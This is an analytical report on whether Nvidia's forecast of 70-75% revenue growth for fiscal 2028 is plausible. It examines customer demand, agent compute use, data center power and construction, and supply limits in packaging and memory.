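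These doubts had been around for months. Otto's February preview mentions concern about "overbuilding for AI", and the August one mentions questions about the timing of growth and the size of the market. Singh and Ajmera, also of Reuters, reported that Nvidia's shares had fallen nearly 12% from their May peak as investors asked for evidence that the boom would last.

Analysts who based their estimates on supply had little reason to go higher either. Nvidia disclosed only on 26 August, after they had made those estimates, that its commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity had jumped from $119 billion to $279 billion. Some of that increase reflects higher memory prices, and the purchases are spread over several years, so it doesn't translate directly into more chips. But it was the best public sign that Nvidia had secured enough supply for a much bigger year.

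### How estimates moved after the call

At least 10 brokerages raised their price targets, Singh and Ajmera report. Wedbush raised its target by $15 to $345, and Rosenblatt by $65 to $390, according to Benzinga's *Nvidia Stock 'Valuation Remains Conservative'* (2026). Morningstar's estimate for fiscal 2028 had also been about $570 billion. It raised its estimate of what a share is worth from $280 to $310 and said it expected the forecast to prove conservative.

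The price targets rose by about 5% to 20%, while expected revenue for fiscal 2028 rose by 22%, from $570 billion to $695 billion. Like the share price, the targets rose by less than the revenue forecast, probably because of the same lower margins and doubts about later years.

Simon Leopold of Raymond James was less cautious, writing that revenue of $1 trillion in fiscal 2029 "seems possible", 赵 reports. Reaching that from $695 billion would take 44% growth, the same rate that analysts had expected for fiscal 2028 before the call. The old fiscal 2029 consensus was just under $750 billion, only about 8% above $695 billion, so analysts who accepted Nvidia's forecast had to either raise their fiscal 2029 estimates too or predict a sharp slowdown.

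## Who is expected to buy the chips

At 70% growth, customers would buy close to $700 billion of products from Nvidia in fiscal 2028. More than 90% of Nvidia's revenue now comes from data centers, and the company splits that revenue between hyperscalers and ACIE, which covers all other data center customers. The first three rows below use Nvidia's restated figures. The last row uses rounded figures from the November results call, as translated in Eastmoney's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026).

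| Quarter to | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share of data center revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% |
| October 2026 | $60 billion | $47 billion | 44% |

In the quarter to July, ACIE grew 25% from the previous quarter and 138% from a year earlier, while hyperscalers grew 13% and 102%. Kress expected ACIE to drive most of the next quarter's growth too, according to FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), a transcript of the August call. Hyperscaler purchases accelerated sooner than she had expected, rising 23% in the quarter to October, compared with 18% for ACIE. Rubin brought in almost $20 billion in its first quarter on sale.

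### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

Capital spending is investment in long-lived assets such as buildings and computers. Kress expected the five largest hyperscalers to raise theirs from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, while Morningstar thought the market assumed $1.0 trillion or less. Kress didn't name the five or say whose estimate she was using. Large companies usually give firm guidance for the current year only, so the 2027 figure was probably an estimate of budgets that had not been set. Nvidia benefits from high expectations and was already encouraging them in November 2025, when it forecast trillions of dollars of AI infrastructure spending by the end of the decade (Goldman, 2025, *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts trillions in AI infrastructure spending*).

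A rough calculation shows how much depends on the $1.3 trillion. It assumes that revenue in the current quarter is split between the business lines as it was last quarter, that hyperscale revenue then grows at the same rate as capital spending, and that Edge Computing (PCs, cars and robots) grows 20%. ACIE then has to supply the rest of the 75% growth Nvidia now forecasts.

| | Fiscal 2027 | Fiscal 2028, if the top five spend $1.3 trillion | Fiscal 2028, if they spend $1.0 trillion |
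|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | $219 billion | $356 billion | $274 billion |
| Edge Computing | $31 billion | $37 billion | $37 billion |
| ACIE | $174 billion | $348 billion | $430 billion |
| Total | $424 billion | $741 billion | $741 billion |

Even if Kress is right about capital spending, ACIE revenue would have to double. (At the original 70%, it would have to grow by 88%.) Doubling matches the growth rate Huang gave in August for customers other than hyperscalers, so the company's figures are at least consistent with each other. If the five companies spend only $1.0 trillion, ACIE would have to grow about two and a half times, unless Nvidia won a larger share of the hyperscalers' budgets. Nvidia might win a larger share, since it is raising prices and sells more equipment for each data center than it used to. The calculation is also approximate because Nvidia's Hyperscale line may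 include more than five customers.

Kress's better evidence is the cloud industry's backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. It rose from just over $2 trillion in August to $2.5 trillion in November, and the hyperscalers' cloud revenue growth had sped up for six quarters in a row. Signed contracts are firmer than spending plans, but some of the largest are with AI labs, which can pay only if their own revenue keeps growing quickly or investors keep funding them.

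### Amazon's 2 million GPUs

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, will install its additional 2 million GPUs over two years, from the third quarter of fiscal 2027 through the second quarter of fiscal 2029, which ends in July 2028. It will also take Vera CPUs, some in Rubin systems and some on their own.

Kress gave no price, but NVIDIA's estimate for another project suggests a rough one. The company expects about 1.5 million GPUs at a planned campus in Ohio to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, or $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including the surrounding equipment. At that rate, the AWS purchase would be worth $200 billion to $267 billion. If AWS installed the GPUs at an even pace, half would arrive in fiscal 2028 and account for 14% to 19% of $695 billion in revenue. This share is probably too high, since the first deliveries may be cheaper Blackwell chips and AWS may use some of its own networking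 equipment.

Kress said AWS "is deploying" the GPUs but did not describe the payment terms or any right to cancel. Still, Amazon designs its own AI chips, so a purchase of this size is good evidence that those chips do not yet meet its needs.

### Neoclouds, governments, start-ups and other companies

Neoclouds appear to be the largest group within ACIE. Kress expected their data centers to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier. Some, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, serve mainly large technology companies and labs. Others serve a single country or region, such as Firebird in Armenia, Yotta in India and Cassava Technologies across Africa.

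National AI projects also work mainly through these regional companies. Governments want computing power within their borders and under local control. Kress said governments will give a local cloud company land and electricity on terms they would never offer a foreign hyperscaler. Nvidia's revenue from such projects grew 35% in the quarter to July and more than tripled over the year. In Japan, the national AI company Noetra plans to build its own open models on Nvidia's equipment.

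Companies outside the technology industry buy much less. Over the twelve months to July, carmakers bought $8 billion of equipment for their own premises, and financial firms, manufacturers and health care companies together bought $7 billion. ACIE revenue must have been over $100 billion in that period, so these industries' direct purchases made up less than 15% of it. They also use Nvidia's chips through cloud services, but those chips appear in the accounts as purchases by cloud companies.

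Start-ups mostly rent as well. Kress said that investors put more than $400 billion of venture capital into AI in the first half of 2026, compared with $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70% of such funding goes to computing. That would be $280 billion, over $100 billion more than Nvidia's revenue in the first half of its fiscal year. The start-ups can't have spent it all yet. Some of it will pay for chips in fiscal 2028, which supports the forecast, but part of the demand therefore depends on investors' willingness to keep funding AI. Kress also said nearly 20 companies "running primarily" on Nvidia's platform had annual revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in late 2025. AI did not create all of that revenue, since one of her examples was Figma, a design software company that did well before the AI boom.

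Estrada (2026), in *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from customers beyond hyperscalers*, took the split between hyperscalers and ACIE as evidence that Nvidia no longer depends on four or five technology companies' budgets. This is true of the direct buyers, but Nvidia attributes part of ACIE's growth in the quarter to July to hyperscalers renting from AI clouds. In the following quarter, Kress also cited frontier labs, which had started to build their own data centers. When a lab stops renting from Microsoft and buys its own racks, revenue moves from Hyperscale to ACIE even if the lab needs no more chips than before.

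The labs may matter more to the forecast than either line suggests. In November, Kress expected the main frontier labs to account for about 15% of data center revenue this year, or roughly $59 billion. In August she had expected labs that rely on Nvidia's financial support to make up about a quarter of its business next year, which would be about $185 billion at 75% growth. If the two figures cover roughly the same companies, the labs would supply about 40% of the expected increase in revenue. Kress defined the groups differently, and it isn't clear how she counted chips that labs rent, so the true share could be far from 40%. But if it is close, a bad year for OpenAI or Anthropic would hurt hyperscalers, neoclouds and Nvidia together.

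### Why agents use more computing

An agent could need Huang's 15 to 100 times as much computing as a person because it reads and writes more tokens, the words or pieces of words that models process, and each token takes computing. Suppose a person asks a chatbot a question and gets a 500-token answer. An agent fixing a fault in a program might search the code, write a change, run the tests, read the errors and try again. If it takes 40 steps and writes 500 tokens at each, it produces 40 times as much text. It also has to take account of everything from the earlier steps, although software can reuse some of that work.

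Huang's range is therefore plausible for a single task, but he offered no measurements, and total demand depends on two other things as well:

total computing = number of tasks × tokens per task × computing per token

Agents raise the number of tokens per task. They probably raise the number of tasks too, because they can run all day without anyone typing. Huang expected Nvidia, which has about 40,000 employees, to eventually have 400,000 or even 4 million agents. But the computing needed per token falls as chips and software improve. If it fell by 90% while agents used ten times as many tokens per task, the same number of tasks would need no more computing than before.

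In November, Kress said weekly token volume on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, had grown about 35-fold in a year and 3.5-fold in the past three months. She also said agents accounted for about 80% of tokens, though she may have meant only those on OpenRouter. OpenRouter handles a small part of the world's AI use, and its customers are mostly developers, who adopted agents early, so its volume has probably grown far faster than AI use overall.

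Token prices had also fallen by almost 60% since May, so customers had to use about two and a half times as many tokens to spend the same amount. Use on OpenRouter grew faster than that, and so did the business of at least one big lab. Kress put Anthropic's annualized revenue, its current pace extended over a full year, at $81 billion at the end of October. That equals nearly a fifth of Nvidia's expected revenue for fiscal 2027, and it comes from customers who pay for AI, not from investors.

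Rental prices may be the most convincing evidence, because they are what users pay for the chips themselves. Kress said that some customers had renewed multi-year contracts for Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and that the rental price of the B300, a Blackwell Ultra GPU, had risen more than 60% since its launch. Old computer chips normally get cheaper, especially when new ones do far more work with the same electricity. If customers will pay more for a Hopper chip than they did years ago, they must have profitable uses for it and no easy way to get something better. But "up to twice" describes only the largest increase, and Kress chose which prices to mention. High rents also reflect the current shortage, and could fall during fiscal 2028 if millions of new GPUs came into use faster than customers found work for them.

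Nvidia does not report separate revenue for training and inference, as Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*. Agents mainly add to inference, so outsiders can't tell how much of Nvidia's growth comes from agents and how much comes from labs training larger models. CPU sales offer a small clue, since agents spend part of their time running ordinary software, which needs CPUs. Kress expects Nvidia's CPU revenue to more than double in fiscal 2028.

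### Forecasts and orders

The 100% growth in demand comes from customers' forecasts, which they can usually change at little cost. Purchase orders are firmer, and by August Nvidia had them for Vera Rubin from every major hyperscaler, AI cloud and maker of complete systems. Kress did not say how large the orders were or how far into fiscal 2028 they ran. Nvidia also mentions "large, multi-quarter agreements" with some customers with strong credit ratings. So some of the 100% is under contract, but the published figures don't show how much.

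In a shortage, a cloud company that needs 100,000 GPUs may request 150,000 if it expects to receive two-thirds of what it requests. It could also order from several suppliers and cancel whichever order would arrive last, a practice the chip industry calls double ordering.

Nvidia could count the same demand more than once even if every customer were honest. Suppose a lab wants to rent 100,000 GPUs and asks three cloud providers for offers. Each provider may include the contract in the forecast it sends to Nvidia, which would then count demand for 300,000. The overlap between ACIE and Hyperscale makes this more likely, because the demand from a hyperscaler that plans to rent from a neocloud might appear in both companies' forecasts.

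A small amount of duplication would close the gap between demand and supply. If Nvidia grows 70%, the unmet demand disappears if 15% of the forecast purchases are duplicates or overoptimistic. At 75% growth, the threshold is 12.5%. Any more than that would cut into the revenue Nvidia has forecast.

Nvidia has some protection against this. Kress said in November that the company allocates chips according to whether a customer's data center and financing are ready, and charges all customers on the same basis. A buyer with no building or electricity therefore gains little by asking for more chips. Kress also said that the 75% forecast accounts for data center readiness, the strength of end-user demand and customers' ability to raise money. That makes it more reliable than a sum of requests, but it could still count the same demand more than once if several cloud companies each have a building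 ready for the same lab.

Nvidia has a good record on earlier demand figures. Data center revenue from the start of fiscal 2026 to October 2026 was about $466 billion, and guidance for the current quarter implies roughly $120 billion more. Even without older Hopper chips, the total should comfortably pass the $500 billion that Huang had expected through 2026. The August forecasts for the next quarter also turned into sales. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports data center revenue of $107.6 billion, compared with the $101.9 billion that analysts expected. This makes serious double ordering less likely but doesn't rule it out, because customers take every chip they can get during a shortage, and duplicate orders tend to come to light only when supply catches up.

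### Custom chips

Nvidia's largest customers also design chips to replace some of its products. They have a strong motive, since about three-quarters of what they pay Nvidia is gross margin. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars a year on GPUs could pay for a large design team and still save money if its own chip performs well enough.

Google has been designing its own chips the longest and develops its Gemini models largely on those chips, called TPUs. Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, pointed out on the August call that OpenAI and Anthropic were designing chips too, even as Nvidia invested in both. Days earlier, OpenAI had claimed that its Jalapeño chip was better than Nvidia's Blackwell.

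Huang replied that many custom chips do only inference, and only for one cloud or one service. Nvidia's systems can prepare data and train, refine and run a model, and they are available in every cloud. He thought the labs would want to offer their services around the world, often from data centers that other companies had built, and that Nvidia's equipment would already be there. He also stressed that a one-gigawatt data center now costs about $60 billion. An owner who spends that much wants equipment that will still be useful if a different kind of model becomes popular or the first tenant leaves.

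This argument is strong for neoclouds and governments, which rent to many kinds of user and mostly lack the engineers to design a chip. Lenders probably like it too, because they can find another customer for a standard GPU more easily than for a chip that only one company uses. The argument is weaker for Google or OpenAI, which run their own models for huge numbers of people and so can be fairly sure of keeping a specialized chip busy for years. Nvidia itself describes inference as its dominant workload, so a chip that can only do inference still competes for the larger part of the market. Nvidia has begun to sell its own specialized inference system, Groq 3 LPX, for services that need very fast answers, though Huang expected the vast majority of data centers to use only Vera Rubin.

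Kress said that Nvidia was gaining share but gave no figures. Hyperscale revenue offers some indirect evidence. It grew by only 13% in the quarter to July, possibly because hyperscalers were moving work to their own chips or because they were waiting for Rubin. It grew by 23% in the next quarter, when Rubin arrived, which fits the second explanation better.

In the calculation above, Nvidia's hyperscale revenue equals about 27% of the top five's $1.3 trillion in capital spending. A fall to 24% in fiscal 2028 would reduce that revenue by about $39 billion, or 5% of Nvidia's total forecast revenue. Nvidia probably wouldn't lose the full amount while customers want more GPUs than it can make, because other buyers would take the chips that Google or Amazon left. Makers of custom chips also can't expand freely, because they need memory and manufacturing capacity from many of the same suppliers.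 The risk is greater in later years, when supply may have caught up with demand and customers can choose on price.

### Why the forecast leaves out China

Nvidia's forecast leaves out data center computing products for China partly because they need US licences and partly because Chinese customers have not placed the orders Nvidia expected. In Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress says that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in China that quarter, and blames geopolitics and growing competition in the Chinese market. Nvidia therefore had good reason to leave these sales out of a forecast for a whole year.

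A full year of sales to China at the pace of the quarter to July would add less than one percentage point to growth, at a lower profit margin than Nvidia's other sales. A real reopening of the market could add much more, but Nvidia shows no sign of expecting one. EconoTimes reports that Nvidia's guidance for the quarter to January 2027 also excludes Chinese data center computing revenue. New US export rules have since added to the uncertainty.

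## How many data centers the forecast implies

AI data centers range from single buildings to campuses that use as much electricity as a city, so the industry measures them by power. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Nvidia's data center revenue is then the product of two numbers:

data center revenue = gigawatts equipped × revenue per gigawatt

Nvidia gives an estimate of its revenue per gigawatt, so anyone can convert the forecast into gigawatts and compare the result with the data centers under construction.

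### What Nvidia earns per gigawatt

On the August call, Kress put Nvidia's "revenue opportunity" per gigawatt at roughly $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin. Huang put the total cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $60 billion, up from about $30 billion five years ago. If the $30 billion describes a Hopper data center, Nvidia's share of the total grew from 60% to 67%, and $22 billion of the $30 billion increase went to Nvidia. These are round numbers, and Huang also spoke of "$50 billion data centers" on the same call.

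Nvidia earns more per gigawatt partly because it sells more kinds of equipment. Huang described a Hopper data center as GPUs plus one type of network, InfiniBand. A Vera Rubin data center can also include Nvidia's CPUs, several more types of network and Groq accelerators. Nvidia also fits more computing into each rack, but denser racks draw more power, so this raises revenue per gigawatt only if a rack's price rises faster than its power use. Higher prices also account for some of the increase. Nvidia has not said how much each factor contributes, or whether the $40 billion already includes the price increases planned for early fiscal 2028.

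Kress said that Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the output per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra, at 1/35 of the cost per token. These are a vendor's claims, and she did not say which models or settings they apply to. If the revenue figures are right, the two numbers can't come from the same test. Equipment that produced 30 times the output and cost 60% more per gigawatt would cut the equipment cost per token about 19-fold (30 ÷ 1.6), not 35-fold. Each number is probably the best result from a different comparison. But Rubin can fall far short of both and still be worth buying. If it only doubled the output per gigawatt, customers would still pay Nvidia 20% less for the same output.

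### From dollars to gigawatts

Data centers supplied 92.5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July. The same share of $695 billion, the midpoint of the August estimates for fiscal 2028, is about $640 billion:

- At the Vera Rubin figure, $640 billion ÷ $40 billion = 16 GW.
- At the Blackwell figure, $640 billion ÷ $25 billion ≈ 26 GW.

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.25 GW of computing equipment, is the largest AI data center known to the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. Nvidia's customers would need to fill the equivalent of 13 to 21 such sites in one year. At Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, even 16 GW would cost them $960 billion in total.

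The true number depends on how quickly Rubin replaces Blackwell. The table also shows the result for data center revenue of about $700 billion, the amount implied by Nvidia's November forecast of 75% growth.

| Rubin's share of data center revenue | Gigawatts for $640 billion | Gigawatts for $700 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 26 | 28 |
| 50% | 21 | 23 |
| 75% | 18 | 20 |
| 100% | 16 | 18 |

Rubin made up about 19% of data center revenue in its first quarter. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers got it running in about a month, half the time Grace Blackwell took. Given this quick start, a guess of about three-quarters of data center revenue for all of fiscal 2028 seems reasonable. An improved version, Vera Rubin Ultra, is due in 2027, and Huang expects revenue per gigawatt to keep rising, which would slightly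 lower the number of gigawatts the forecast implies.

Several other assumptions matter:

- **Customers buy everything from Nvidia.** Some will use their own networking equipment, and most will probably do without Groq accelerators. If Nvidia earned $35 billion per gigawatt from Rubin, $640 billion would fill 18 GW instead of 16.
- **Prices stay the same.** If the $40 billion leaves out a price increase of, say, 15%, the true figure is $46 billion and the answer drops to 14 GW.
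- **All the equipment goes into new capacity.** A customer who replaces old GPUs in an existing building adds to Nvidia's revenue without needing another site or much more power.

### A check against the Ohio campus

The planned Ohio campus, which Nvidia is supporting with guarantees, provides a check on the figure of $40 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia expects the 1.5 million GPUs there to use the first 4.25 GW, so its revenue estimate of $150 billion to $200 billion works out to $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt, with a midpoint of $41 billion. The two figures agree, but both come from Nvidia, so the agreement shows only that the company's estimates are consistent with each other.

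Nvidia's gigawatt figures probably count only IT power, which runs the computers, and exclude power for cooling and other equipment. Spreading the campus's 4.25 GW over 1.5 million GPUs gives 2.8 kilowatts each, or about 204 kilowatts for a rack of 72. Quartz (2026) puts current Nvidia racks at 120 to 140 kilowatts and forecasts more than 200 for the next generation. If Rubin racks need that much, 4.25 GW would leave almost nothing for cooling.

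The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracks have 15.7 GW of IT power but need 20.4 GW in total, or 30% more. At that ratio, 16 GW of Nvidia equipment would require about 21 GW from the grid or on-site generators.

### More revenue than power

The same method gives about 15 GW for fiscal 2027, when most of the equipment is Blackwell (roughly $378 billion ÷ $25 billion per GW). If Rubin supplies three-quarters of data center revenue in fiscal 2028, Nvidia would equip about 18 GW that year. Revenue would grow by 70% while the power needed for new equipment grew by about a fifth. The rest of the growth would come from higher revenue per gigawatt.

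This makes the forecast easier to believe. Nvidia's customers need to open only slightly more capacity than in fiscal 2027, rather than 70% more, which would be very hard because sites take years to prepare. But fiscal 2027 was already a huge year. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the five main makers up to the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overheads, which is close to the peak demand of New York State. Nvidia alone would equip about 33 GW in the two years that followed, and more if its gigawatt figures exclude cooling.

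(Lower estimates of the world total often count only the chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives "over 10 gigawatts" for almost the same chips. Epoch AI multiplies the power of the chips by 2.5 to get its 30 GW.)

### Construction and electricity

The energy research firm BloombergNEF counted 23.1 GW of data center IT capacity under construction worldwide at the end of September 2025, 15.9 GW of it in the United States. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that builders started 3.8 GW in the third quarter of 2025, 16% less than in the previous quarter, though late reporting probably explains the drop.

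At 3.8 to 4.5 GW a quarter, builders would have started another 19 to 23 GW by the end of 2026. Adding the 23.1 GW gives 42 to 46 GW that could conceivably open by January 2028. Nvidia's 33 GW would fit within this total, but the total includes non-AI data centers, and other companies' AI chips need space too. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's figures, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 60%. If the other chips need power in proportion, all AI chips together would need about 55 GW.

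The 2025 pace of construction is therefore too slow to support Nvidia's forecast. It has probably risen since, because Arnold expected the 14 largest listed data center operators to increase their capital spending by about two-thirds in 2026. That spending also pays for chips, so construction may not have grown by the same proportion.

Construction time is the other constraint. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that, according to Epoch AI, large sites take from just over one year to about 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to operation. Most of the buildings for fiscal 2028 must therefore already be under construction, and most companies that decide to build in early 2027 will be too late. The Ohio campus is also too late, since Nvidia expects its first part to be ready in fiscal 2029.

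Estimates of available power suggest a tight year. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimated that AI data centers in the United States would need 20 to 30 GW in total by late 2027. If two-thirds of Nvidia's 33 GW went to the United States, roughly the country's share of construction in the BloombergNEF count, that would be 22 GW before counting older chips and other makers' chips. The estimate now looks too low, since the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks, most of them American, already have 20.4 GW. The country as a whole has enough electricity, since 30 GW is only about 5% of average US generating capacity, but delivering a gigawatt to a particular site by a particular date is much harder.

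The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* describes slow grid connections as a constraint. Developers are responding with plans for gas-fired power stations next to their data centers, mostly in the United States, but satellite tracking shows that many of these projects are still at an early stage. It is also hard for a small local power station to follow the large, rapid swings in an AI data center's demand. Data center operators have conditional agreements to buy power from 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 GW at the end of 2024, but these reactors are not yet commercial and will almost certainly arrive too late for fiscal 2028.

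The forecast is still possible. Kress said in November that Nvidia had taken data center readiness into account, and the company knows far more about its customers' plans than outside researchers do. The public figures suggest that the industry can probably power 16 to 20 GW of new Nvidia equipment if construction sped up in 2026 as spending did. Powering 26 GW looks much harder, so meeting the forecast depends on selling mostly Rubin as well as on finding sites.

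### From shipping to switching on

Nvidia can book revenue from a chip before the customer has installed the racks, connected power and cooling, and tested the system. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) notes that Amazon would have bought chips for its large Indiana site some time before they came online. Epoch AI's sales data therefore counts chips that are ready to install, which is more than the number in use.

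A short delay between sale and use matters when sales are growing fast. If Nvidia's revenue rises steadily to about $218 billion in the last quarter of fiscal 2028, as in the earlier example, that quarter accounts for almost a third of the year's sales. If every system also took three months to start working, the equipment customers switched on during fiscal 2028 would be what Nvidia sold from November 2026 to October 2027, worth about $600 billion instead of $695 billion. At the Vera Rubin figure, that is about 14 GW instead of 16.

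If data centers are late, customers may store the chips for a while. Nvidia's revenue would hold up at first but weaken later, when customers with full warehouses cut their next orders. This risk helps explain why Nvidia gives priority to customers whose data centers are ready.

### How much computing capacity this adds

Revenue and computing capacity can grow at very different rates. If Nvidia charges 15% more for the same rack, its revenue rises but computing capacity does not. Capacity can also grow without more revenue, as when a new GPU does twice the work for the same price.

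Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents. One unit is the number of 8-bit calculations per second that an H100, a Hopper GPU, can do in theory. The world had over 15 million units in January 2026. Capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (likely range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling roughly every seven months.

To estimate roughly whether Nvidia's forecast would keep up that pace, we can use the density of Colossus 2 and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which both have about 1.2 million units per gigawatt of IT power. At that density, Nvidia's 15 GW in fiscal 2027 adds 18 million units. If Nvidia supplies 60% of new capacity, the world total reaches about 45 million in January 2027, about three times the figure a year earlier and close to the trend. For fiscal 2028, the table assumes that Nvidia equips 18 GW and keeps its 60% share.

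| Average computing per gigawatt in new Nvidia equipment | World total in January 2028 | Growth in one year |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in fiscal 2027 | about 80 million | 1.8-fold |
| 1.4 times as much | about 100 million | 2.2-fold |
| Twice as much | about 120 million | 2.6-fold |
| Three times as much | about 155 million | 3.4-fold |

The second row follows the recent trend in computing per gigawatt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, so computing per gigawatt at the biggest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. A new generation of chips may well raise it by more than that. But to keep the world's capacity growing 3.3-fold a year, Rubin would have to raise the average for all equipment sold about threefold, and some of that equipment will still be Blackwell.

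Nvidia could therefore meet its forecast in full even if growth in AI computing slowed. Capacity would still roughly double or more in a year. Useful output could also grow faster than the figures in the table, because H100 equivalents leave out gains from better software, faster memory and calculations with fewer than 8 bits. The 30-fold improvement Nvidia claims for Rubin is in tokens produced, which all of these gains increase, so it can't simply replace the multipliers in the first column.

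## Why supply limits growth, and what that does to profit margins

Even if enough data centers are ready on time, Nvidia can deliver only as much equipment as its suppliers can help it build. Nvidia gave this as the reason for forecasting 70% growth when customers' plans pointed to about 100%. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, therefore stresses that the number is not a forecast of demand. In August, customers wanted about $123 billion more than Nvidia expected to deliver.

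In November, Kress raised the forecast to 75% and cited better supply. Because fiscal 2027 revenue was also higher than Nvidia had expected, planned deliveries for fiscal 2028 rose from about $695 billion to $741 billion, or 7% in less than three months. But on 1 December, about a week after the board reinstated Huang as chief executive, Kress told a UBS conference that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

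### Why Huang would not name a bottleneck

An AI rack needs processors, memory, circuit boards, cables and cooling in fixed proportions, so the scarcest part determines how many racks Nvidia can finish. If it has GPUs for 100 racks but memory for 85, it can ship 85 racks, and the remaining GPUs sit in a warehouse.

In August, Huang declined to rank the supply constraints for Jim Schneider. He joked that companies' share prices had doubled the day after he had dinner with them, and said the entire supply chain was "running flat out". He had a commercial reason to be vague, since a supplier that knows it is the bottleneck can charge more. But the whole chain may really have been at its limit. If Nvidia orders every other part to match the scarcest one, as a sensible planner would, then after a few months it would have enough of everything for roughly 70% growth and not much more.

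### Chips and packaging

TSMC makes the main processors. It prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers, a process that takes months, and cuts each wafer into chips. Vera Rubin systems use two generations of its technology, 5-nanometre and the newer 3-nanometre, according to Supply Chain Market's *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout* (2026), a copy of a company announcement. A new chip factory takes years to build, so output in fiscal 2028 depends mostly on factories that already exist or are nearly finished. TSMC can also improve its yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If yield rises from 60% to 66%, the same wafers produce 10% more usable chips. Huang expected such gains during the year.

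The next step, advanced packaging, joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the GPU and several stacks of memory sit side by side on a layer of fine wiring, which lets them exchange data much faster than they could across an ordinary circuit board. This assembly goes onto a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the rest of the computer. Amkor and SPIL also do packaging for Nvidia. The substrates come from companies such as IBIDEN, Unimicron, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics.

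The best evidence that packaging and substrates are scarce is that Nvidia is paying suppliers to expand. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts. The extra capacity is due from 2027 through 2028. In November, Nvidia added agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates from existing factories (NVIDIA, 2026).

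Much of this capacity will come too late for the forecast, because fiscal 2028 ends in January 2028. Amkor plans to complete its packaging expansion at the end of 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Targets 2.5 Times Current Substrate Capacity Over Three Years* (2026). Reaching 2.5 times current substrate capacity in three years means growth of about 36% a year if the increase is even, about half the forecast rate of revenue growth. Nvidia can still meet the forecast, since suppliers may add more of the capacity early and each Rubin system brings in more money than a Blackwell one. But the target suggests that the number of chips will grow far more slowly than revenue.

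### Memory

The shortage is clearest in memory. A GPU can process data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only large suppliers.

On the August call, Kress told investors that NVIDIA faced "extreme pricing conditions in memory". Prices had risen more than the company expected, and she thought they would rise further the following year. She did not single out any other component in this way.

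HBM takes much more silicon per gigabyte than the memory in phones and PCs, and the same companies make both. When they make more memory for AI, they can make less for everyone else. This has affected Nvidia as a seller too. It reported that high memory and system prices had slowed its sales for consumer PCs in the quarter to July.

Kress presented the memory shortage partly as good news, because the AI boom that makes memory scarce also drives Nvidia's growth. Her account of the cause is fair, but the shortage also gives memory makers a bigger share of what customers pay for an AI system.

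### Racks and cooling

Foxconn and other contract manufacturers assemble the chips, boards and cables into racks. The racks need liquid cooling because air can't carry the heat away fast enough, and specialists such as Vertiv sell the pumps and heat exchangers.

Supply looks less tight at this step than in memory. Huang said customers have to line up cooling and construction workers years ahead, but he did not say that either was holding back shipments. Customers also got their first Rubin racks running quickly, which suggests that manufacturers were not struggling to build them. A shortage could still appear here when volumes rise, since Rubin brought in only about a fifth of data center revenue in its first quarter.

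### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments, the purchases it has promised its suppliers, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July, and Nvidia attributed the increase mainly to memory. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* attributes the whole $160 billion increase to memory, which goes slightly further than Nvidia did. The total reached $390 billion by 25 October.

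The October increase of $111 billion understates Nvidia's new commitments, because the total falls whenever suppliers deliver. Parts and other direct costs for the quarter's sales came to about $29 billion. If deliveries were at least that large, Nvidia made new commitments of at least $140 billion.

NVIDIA gave this schedule for the $279 billion:

| Fiscal year | Committed purchases as of 26 July 2026 |
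|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | $92 billion |
| 2028 | $87 billion |
| 2029 | $88 billion |
| 2030 | $6 billion |
| 2031 | $5 billion |
| 2032 and later | $1 billion |

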